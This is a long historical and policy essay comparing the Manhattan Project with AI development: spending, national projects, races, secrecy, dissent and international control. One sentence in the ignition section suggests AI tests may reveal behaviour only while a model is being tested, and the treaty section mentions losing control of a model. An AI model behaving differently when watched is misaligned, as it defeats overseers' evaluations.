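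The Manhattan Project also had an unusual concentration of talent. Physicists who had fled Central Europe joined a strong new generation of Americans, and because of the war, nearly all of them worked on one task. AI researchers are still divided among companies that compete to hire them. A government could bring them together only by outbidding the companies or compelling the researchers.

Martin and Halina's view that spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project required a rich state, and probably a war, is now plainly wrong.

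The role of fear is harder to judge. Martin and Halina saw no threat driving AI development that was as frightening as the prospect of a German bomb. Rivalry with China has since added some urgency, but the United States and China are not at war, and an AI researcher who loses interest can take another job.

Martin and Halina did accept one similarity: building a technology is not the same as managing it well. They suggested a better comparison was the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece before governments regulated it.

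### The spending compared

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 percent of US GDP, which was its share in the most expensive year, not an average. The Congressional Research Service gives the same share but dates the peak to 1946, which must be a mistake or a quirk of the accounts. Monthly figures that Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, posted beneath Wellerstein's article on the workforce show spending of $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. US GDP in 1944 was about $224 billion, so the peak share was 0.42 percent.

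In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho calculated that 0.4 percent of GDP was about $122 billion, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. If the economy has grown by 5 percent in dollar terms since then, GDP is now about $32 trillion and the Manhattan Project equivalent is $128 billion a year.

Each of the four largest spenders now exceeds that by itself. Fitzgerald lists their plans for 2026 as $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Their combined spending has nearly tripled in two years, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, earned $115.8 billion in revenue in one quarter, as Xinhua reported in November 2026, and about 93 percent of it came from data centers.

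| | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project in 1944 | $0.94 billion | 0.4% |
| The same share of today's economy | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta's capital spending, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.4–0.5% |
| Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, times four | $463 billion | 1.4% |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from these companies, so the last two rows overlap. Not all of the capital spending is for AI, but even a third of it would be $240 billion, nearly twice the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak.

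Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects." They are right about the money, but the companies use it differently. Groves spent everything on bombs, while an AI company divides its chips between training new models and running existing ones for customers, and its rivals repeat much of the same work.

A government could no longer outspend everyone else as the American government did in 1942. Levin and Maas defined a crash program for AGI as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they thought only a few rich states could afford. Ten times Google's capital spending would be $2 trillion a year, or about 6 percent of American GDP, which is fifteen times the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

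### What a government could add

In Chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027 people in Washington would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project but is not an AGI version of it. If the government did start such a project, it might mainly combine what the companies already have.

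Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how large a model such a project could train. They assumed that the government would start the project, that it would take over the private sector's AI chips, and that political support would be no obstacle. They also assumed it would spend $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 percent of GDP, the same share they give for all of NASA at the height of the Apollo program, and twice the Manhattan Project's share.

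Berg and Ho first estimated how much computing the money would buy. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware and assumed that chips would give 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. If the project used all its chips for one 100-day training run, at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A separate estimate based on Nvidia's sales gave 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the first method would give about 6 × 10²⁸, half its earlier result.

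Berg and Ho calculate that putting the country's existing AI chips under one organization would, without new money, give the largest project four to five times its current computing power and bring progress in computing forward by about a year. Since private companies already spend far more than $244 billion, this pooling is most of what a government could offer. A year could matter a great deal to someone who thinks the country in second place will lose everything, but otherwise it is a modest gain for taking over an industry.

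Even that year is uncertain. Developers normally test each increase in size with smaller experiments, which take time however many chips they have. Berg and Ho suggest this is one reason GPT-4.5 took longer to train than OpenAI expected. They also warn that the government might start such a project only because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips.

A government could probably help more with electricity. The training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the president put a project's orders ahead of everyone else's. Groves had a similar priority for scarce materials. Oak Ridge used nearer 0.9 percent of the nation's electricity, according to records Wellerstein cites in the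 comments under his article on costs, than the commonly claimed seventh, which Gosling repeats. But the government could speed up permits and power lines for private companies without a Manhattan Project.

The case for a state program is strongest on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and that the technology is too important to leave so exposed. Governments can vet staff and guard buildings in ways that companies would find expensive and unpopular. But the Manhattan Project took these precautions, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Putting the best researchers and most of the chips into one project would also give spies and saboteurs a single target.

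A government can also keep funding a project when investors would stop. By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month, its uranium plants were performing badly and its gun design for a plutonium bomb had failed, at which point private investors might well have pulled out. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons for AI growth to slow before 2030, so public money would make a bigger difference after a crash in AI stocks than it would now.

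Despite these gains, a single program would probably try fewer ideas. Berg and Ho's enormous training run would use the chips that several companies now use to test different approaches and earn money from customers, and taxpayers would have to replace the lost income. Groves paid for several methods at once, but in the autumn of 1942 the scientific committee considered funding only the electromagnetic method, until James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior advisers, persuaded it not to. The centrifuge that the project canceled that November later became the world's standard way of enriching uranium. Canceling it was reasonable for people who needed a bomb before the war ended, but an AI program with a similar deadline could drop the method that would have worked best.

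## What does the making of the bomb show about races, secrecy and dissent?

The Manhattan Project was urgent because its scientists thought that Germany was building a bomb too and had probably started first. German chemists had discovered fission, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. In early 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235. Their memorandum to the British government led to the MAUD Committee. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes their advice that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon, so Britain should start making one at once, if only to deter Germany from using its own.

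### The race with Germany

The fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States would have any. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about the German effort. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. The warning also served his aim of speeding up the American program.

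Germany turned away from building a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces this decision to December 1941, when the war in Russia was going badly and the army received orders to stop research that would not produce results in time. The army returned its uranium project to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, decided that a bomb was hopeless and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, while the uranium project cost an estimated 10 million over the whole war.

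Ord writes that Germany discontinued its bomb program in 1942. Popp and his co-authors argue that Germany never had one, because nobody there had worked out how a bomb would function, something Frisch and Peierls did in a few days. On either account, the United States was racing alone by the time it committed to full production.

The British were the first to suspect this. Early in the war, Peierls read the German physics journals and found leading nuclear physicists still publishing on other subjects, which reassured him. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. It could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear theorist, all too easily, and saw no sign of the huge plants a bomb would need. In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but said he couldn't treat that as final while there were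 definite reasons for doubt.

Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories and papers. In November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies held the German scientists and their equipment.

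By then the project had other reasons to continue. Vannevar Bush had discussed using the bomb against Japan with Roosevelt as early as June 1943. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* attributes the scientists' persistence largely to inertia, since they had come so far and wanted to see the result, and adds that some hoped the bomb would end the war in the Pacific. The money spent was another reason to continue. James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

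Fear of Germany therefore explains why the Americans started building the bomb but not why they finished it. The fear was reasonable in 1942, as Ord and Wellerstein both accept. Groves's standard of proof is harder to defend. He wanted certainty that something did not exist, which no spy could have given him before Germany surrendered.

Separating the causes matters for AI too. American officials and executives often cite China as the reason to hurry. If they learned that no Chinese company could catch up, American companies would still be competing with each other and would still have investors to repay. The news would weaken the case for government help or for light regulation, but it probably wouldn't slow the work much.

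### What the United States and China can see

Compton had to guess what Germany was doing. To find out how good Chinese AI is, an American official can have someone download DeepSeek's model weights and test them. Chinese researchers can likewise study the products American companies sell. Data centers are large and use a lot of electricity, so satellites can photograph them and analysts can estimate how much compute they hold. A mistake as large as the one about Germany would be hard to sustain for three years.

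But a company may keep its best model to itself for months, and the leading American companies don't publish their training methods. A government could also hide a military project inside data centers that look like any others. Each side can still see roughly where the other was a few months ago, which is much more than Compton could see.

Knowing more about a rival's progress slows people down if the rival is far behind, but speeds them up if it is close. Ord gives an example in which ignorance made things worse. After Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, American scientists worried that Germany might have had a reactor for years and might use its radioactive waste as a poison. By mid-1943 some of them were studying how to poison food supplies the same way, and they stopped only after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it. But Ord also thinks that if Germany had known about the American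 program in 1942, it would very likely have expanded its own.

In 1942, knowing how far Germany was from a bomb would have reassured the Americans. Accurate information about AI rivals is often less reassuring because they really are close, as DeepSeek showed when it quickly released a rival to OpenAI's o1. Even reassuring news may come too late to change much. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

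### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered fission, and soon saw that it might be used to make a bomb. Katja Grace studied his efforts in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization that wanted to know whether one far-sighted person had reduced the danger of a new technology. Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's conclusions, it is unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

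In March 1939, experiments in New York and Paris showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* quotes Szilard's later recollection that he had little doubt "the world was headed for grief". He and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but gave in because he was outvoted. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to withhold theirs and published in *Nature* in March and April. According to Grace, the paper on neutron emission caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programs.

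Ord uses this episode to illustrate what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each release something and disagree about whether it is safe, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Fermi avoided the problem by accepting a majority vote, but Joliot-Curie was not part of it. The same thing happens when most AI companies keep their weights private and one publishes a model that is almost as good.

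Szilard had more success later. He persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite worked well in a reactor, and the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper that contained the idea of a plutonium bomb. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* reports that self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

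There is good evidence for that second judgment, because some of the same secrets were published anyway. Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Germany had chosen heavy water for its reactors after its own tests of graphite. Ord thinks those tests were mistaken, while Popp and his co-authors think they were correct for Germany's impure graphite. In June 1940 two Americans, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published evidence that a reactor would produce the element now called plutonium. German physicists read the paper and understood that the new element might make a bomb, but by early 1942 their project had done nothing with the idea.

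Published facts helped Germany little because it wasn't trying hard to build a bomb, but they would have been more useful to a government that was.

### What the Soviet Union learned

By the end of the war the Soviet government was trying hard to build a bomb, and it had spies, so it didn't have to wait for publications. Ord lists what the spies supplied. In September 1941 John Cairncross, the private secretary of a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists were learning of it. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. They had thought reactors needed enriched fuel, because they had only considered mixing the uranium evenly with the material that slows neutrons. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. One Soviet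 estimate put the total material from spies at 10,000 typewritten pages.

Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and opened letters, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that they caught no spies at Los Alamos. Their secrecy sometimes gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans had a bomb program when the names of well-known physicists vanished from the journals. In August 1945 the government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to establish which facts scientists could discuss. The first version mentioned by mistake that reactors can poison themselves, the problem that had shut down Hanford. The next version left that sentence out, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned what the Americans wanted to hide.

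The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity. By most estimates, espionage saved it one or two years. Ord draws on this history to argue that AI developers should do safety work alongside the rest of development. Some people have suggested that a leading developer could build more powerful AI first and do most of the safety work just before reaching human-level systems, while its rivals were still behind. Ord replies that even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years, and competitors would then be so close that there would be almost no time left for safety.

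The dates do not quite support this. Soviet scientists had the plutonium idea in 1943 and the implosion design in 1945, but no bomb until 1949, because they still had to find uranium and build reactors. The leaks left the United States with a shorter lead than it expected, but it still had four years. Whether an AI developer could count on the same delay depends on what its rivals steal. If they get only the ideas, they still need chips and months of training, which might delay them as the need for uranium and reactors delayed the Soviets. If they steal the model weights, they have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

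Ord considers the objection that Soviet spying succeeded for unusual reasons. Many Western intellectuals sympathized with communism, and the Soviet Union was an ally. Fuchs and the other spies mostly acted from conviction and took little or no money. Few AI researchers feel that way about China. But AI companies leak in ways Los Alamos did not. Their researchers move to competitors and take what they know with them, and a product on sale proves that it can be made. The fact that a bomb could be made was among the Manhattan Project's most valuable secrets, and it lasted until Hiroshima. Ord's advice to start safety work early seems right even if the lead is longer than two years, because nobody knows how long it would take.

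### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Secrecy also meant that very few people could check the calculation of whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley was studying how a fission bomb might set off a much larger fusion explosion, in which light nuclei join together. Teller noticed that the heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread across the whole world. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk.

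The physicists had to compare how fast fusing nitrogen would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air would radiate it away. If the losses were larger at every temperature, the reaction would die out however hot it was at the start. Further calculations in 1942 convinced Teller and the rest of the group that the losses would be larger. In a fuller analysis in a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that radiation losses exceeded the gains at any temperature, and that bombs of the kind then planned could not heat enough air anyway. They still called for more work, because nobody had good experimental data on the nitrogen reaction.

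Popular accounts give the safety margin as a probability. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original calculation, denied that it produced any such odds. The margin was the amount by which energy losses exceeded energy gains. Nobody calculated the probability that mattered, which was the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

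Ord thinks this chance was too high. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then. The 1946 calculation did leave more room for error, because it was meant to show that even generous assumptions could not produce a runaway fire, while the Bravo team was predicting a single number. But that margin would not help if the 1946 calculation had left out an important reaction, as the Bravo calculation did.

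This calculation got less outside review than an ordinary academic paper does. Ord suggests the project could have set up a second group to repeat the work independently and a "red team" to argue against going ahead. Germany handled the risk no better. Speer later wrote that Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

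AI companies can't make even an imperfect version of this calculation. The physicists knew which quantity to compute and could use known laws to put a limit on it. Nobody knows how to work out from a model's weights the worst thing it could do, and there is no agreed quantity that must stay below a limit for a model to be safe. Companies instead test their models, which shows how a model behaves in the situations the testers thought of, and perhaps only while it is being tested. When AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent or 20 percent, they are reporting a judgment. The Trinity test also showed that bombs of its size would not ignite the atmosphere, whereas a safe result for one AI model is only weak evidence that a more capable one is safe.

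### Why they kept working

Roberto Tallarita finds several motives among the physicists. Some believed that discovery can't be stopped. Oppenheimer said that scientists find the deep things in science "because it was possible to find them". Another motive was the fear that an enemy would build the bomb first. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realized in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to build one. He started taking sleeping pills and was still taking them 28 years later. Tallarita also points to national prestige, which made governments want the bomb for its own sake, and to disbelief. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity, said in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not think this likely. Tallarita admits to the same weakness about superintelligence, having made no major life changes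 after reading about the danger in 2015.

AI developers likewise say that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be a careful company or a democratic country. Germany's failure to build a bomb counts against the strongest form of this argument, since it had excellent physicists who had read about the possibility of plutonium. Ord counts five major powers that attempted a bomb during the war, and only the American program, with British help, succeeded. Chadwick was right about the longer run, since four more countries had tested bombs by 1964. Perhaps "someone will build it" is true of most feasible technologies over several decades, but a developer who says it about the next three years makes a much stronger claim.

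AI developers have some motives that the Manhattan Project's physicists did not. Many AI researchers own shares in their company and could become rich if it succeeds, whereas nobody at Los Alamos owned shares in the project. AI developers can also hope to cure diseases and make everyone better off, while the physicists were making a weapon. That hope is a better reason to build something than most of the physicists had, but it also makes the risks easier to discount.

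### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He had joined to deter Germany, and he said his reason for being at Los Alamos "ceased to be" when it became clear in late 1944 that there would be no German bomb. The Nuclear Museum also describes his shock in March 1944 when, by his account, Groves said at dinner at Chadwick's house that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

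When Rotblat left the project, security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Pugwash History (2009) adds that his belongings disappeared on the train journey and that he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. So his protest had no chance to spread. Most of the story comes from a 1985 article by Rotblat, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, warns that it is more complicated than it looks.

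Other scientists objected but stayed on the project. Those at Chicago were the most outspoken, probably in part because they had finished most of their work on the reactors and had time to think. According to CERN Courier, they worried about the bombing of a Japanese city and about how anyone would control nuclear materials afterward. In June 1945, a committee led by the physicist James Franck sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a report arguing that a surprise attack would destroy trust and start an arms race. The committee proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who advised the government on the bomb's use, considered a demonstration and reluctantly concluded that it would not work.

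Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 69 others signed, but Truman never saw it. The version of July 17, the day after Trinity, was milder than his first draft. It argued, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that attacks on Japan "could not be justified" until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them.

Scientists had so little influence partly because Roosevelt decided in 1941 to restrict nuclear policy to a small committee, and Bush then told the researchers not to discuss it. Ord calls this a large mistake, since the scientists had done much of the best thinking about what the bomb would mean. In one of the works that Hatz reviewed, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue more broadly that secrecy can badly damage an organization's own deliberations.

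Groves treated Szilard's objections as a security problem. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) reproduces a letter that Groves drafted in October 1942 for the secretary of war to sign. It asked the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien until the end of the war. Nobody sent it, but agents followed Szilard, and in 1943 Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". He seems to have been trying to build an espionage case against Szilard around the time of the petition. But he kept Szilard on the project because he thought Szilard would be more dangerous outside it. Below the article, the biographer William Lanouette adds that Groves later made sure Szilard's contract was not renewed in the spring of 1946.

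### Objecting inside a company

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Associated Press reporting that month, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

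An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. Ord's account of the spies shows that a company has good reasons to protect confidential information, but an employee whose job is to work with outside evaluators has to share some information with them. Similarly, Groves described Szilard as uncooperative on security, while Szilard thought he was warning his country about a disaster. In both cases the employer decided what counted as a breach and held most of the evidence.

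In most ways AI researchers are freer than the wartime scientists were. They can resign without being accused of treason, and they can work for a competitor. The three from OpenAI could put their case to the press at once, while the Army refused to let Szilard publish his petition even after Hiroshima. Since January 2026, California law has also protected some employees of frontier AI companies who report serious dangers. Employees can also put pressure on a company by acting together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, and they largely succeeded. But they were supporting their chief executive, and employees who wanted to slow the company down might find far fewer colleagues to join them.

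A company can use money to do some of what Groves did with agents. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after reporters exposed it. A private employer can also get rid of a critic more easily than Groves could. He kept Szilard because he feared what Szilard might do elsewhere, whereas OpenAI could dismiss three people in a day.

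An AI researcher has much more freedom to leave and speak out than Rotblat had, but perhaps no more freedom to object and keep the job. Being able to object from inside matters more in AI than it did in 1945. Szilard already understood what the bomb would do, so he could have kept warning about it from outside the project. A safety researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to its unreleased models, and knows less about the company's work with each new model it builds.

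## Why did international control of the bomb fail, and could it work for AI?

The Chicago scientists who warned Henry Stimson in June 1945 about an arms race wanted an international agreement to prevent one. Within a year the United States proposed international control, which means placing a dangerous technology, or the materials it needs, under an international authority.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating, but neither did. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to bargain with. When it didn't, he began to support cooperation, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

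### The American plan

Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Oppenheimer led the committee's technical advisers. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. The same mines and plants supply fuel for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would have had to watch every one in every country and guess what the owners intended.

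The committee wanted an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the dangerous parts of the industry. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), it would have owned every uranium mine and refinery, and every plant that made fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction), including Hanford and Oak Ridge. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Denaturing can't ensure this, though physicists then believed it could. Ownership would have made cheating easier to spot, because any uranium mine outside the authority would have been a violation in itself. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

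Bernard Baruch, a financier, changed the American plan before presenting it to the UN on June 14, 1946 (Williams 2005). The original report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL). Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. To prevent any country from blocking punishment, he also proposed abolishing the veto in atomic matters for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union.

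Baruch left mining and refining to private companies. His plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe regard this order as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have pulled out after the survey and lost almost nothing.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with his own plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish its violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

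Only the United States had bombs. It wanted controls before disarmament, and the Soviet Union wanted the reverse. Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviets to reveal their uranium and stop their bomb program while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's timetable would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet program. The two sides also argued at length about the veto, but it mattered less. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was war.

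When the UN commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, so its abstention was enough to defeat the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union had been growing since early 1945. In February and March 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year, the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout the negotiations.

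If that is right, Baruch's harsh terms probably made little difference, and the original report would have failed as well. So people who blame the failure on American greed for an advantage can't show that a fairer offer would have succeeded. But the failure doesn't show that international control is impossible, since several of its causes were specific to 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers knew less about each other then than they do now, and that their interests were more sharply opposed. They wrote this in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so their point about opposed interests looks weaker today.

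The dispute over who should go first could easily return. If the United States and China agreed to freeze AI development, the country in the lead would keep its lead, and the other would have to trust that the freeze was temporary. The problem would be milder than in 1946 because both countries already have advanced models, so neither would be giving up a monopoly.

### How a crisis opened the subject

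Although the plan failed, it is remarkable that the American government proposed it at all. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted a similar proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that plans that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that international politics has broken down. In 1946 the public had just lived through a terrible war and expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in any future one. Governments were already creating new institutions such as the UN, and the atomic scientists, who had suddenly become famous, organized to campaign for international control.

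The opportunity for international control of the bomb lasted less than a year, from Hiroshima to the summer of 1946, so it helped that people like Bush and Oppenheimer had ideas ready. This is a good argument for working out the details of AI treaties before anyone wants to sign them.

But waiting for a crisis would be a poor strategy. Hiroshima made Americans willing to discuss giving up the bomb, but it also made Stalin speed up his own program. An AI disaster might have similarly mixed effects. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, for example, governments might agree on limits, or each might decide that it needed the best models for its own defense.

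### What made the later treaties possible

*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes how the UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952 and how a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, began to apply partial measures in 1957. The agency owns no mines or power stations. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium at its declared sites, looking for missing amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

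The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made these inspections part of a bargain. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members agreed not to build one and to accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

This was possible largely because the treaty did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm first. Both had large arsenals by then and wanted to keep the bomb from other countries; the Soviets were especially worried about West Germany. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and China's first test in 1964 showed that the bomb was spreading. Smaller countries had their own reasons to join. Many relied on an ally for protection, and those that wanted power stations had to buy fuel and equipment from a few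 suppliers, who could insist on inspections.

The treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than half a century later only nine do. It has also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

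*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this, but the partial measures came late. Together, the two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. A similar AI treaty would probably let the leading countries keep their most capable models and focus on preventing everyone else from gaining dangerous abilities. It would do little to stop a leading company from losing control of its own model.

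### Fissile material, chips and weights

Every nuclear agreement depends on physical material that inspectors can find and measure. AI has two possible substitutes for that material, chips and model weights, and controlling one is very different from controlling the other.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Needs uranium and a large enrichment plant or reactor | Needs extremely advanced factories, with most of the best in Taiwan | Expensive to train once, almost free to copy |
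| Detection | Inspectors can weigh it and test for traces | Satellites can find large data centers but can't see what the chips compute | A copy fits on a portable drive |
| Amount needed | Kilograms, a quantity set by physics | Falls every year for a given ability | One copy, plus chips to run it |
| After a theft | The thief has only what was stolen | The thief has chips that become outdated in a few years | The thief can make unlimited copies |

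Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue against nuclear-style control in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only when its members control an input that others can't get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have brought large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better methods also let developers do more with fewer chips.

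Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Countries therefore have less need for the best model, and controls on the best chips would stop fewer of the uses that matter. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for a technology that almost every country uses.

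They are right about weights, because no inspector can get a model back once a company has published it. Their case is weaker on chips, because even large-scale smuggling may supply only a small share of what a country needs. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the largest AI data centers in China. They identified the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images and calculated that these could remove 286 megawatts of heat from four buildings, which limits how much power the computers inside can use. Three of the buildings seemed to be running, and in one image, colored ghosting around the fans showed that they were turning.

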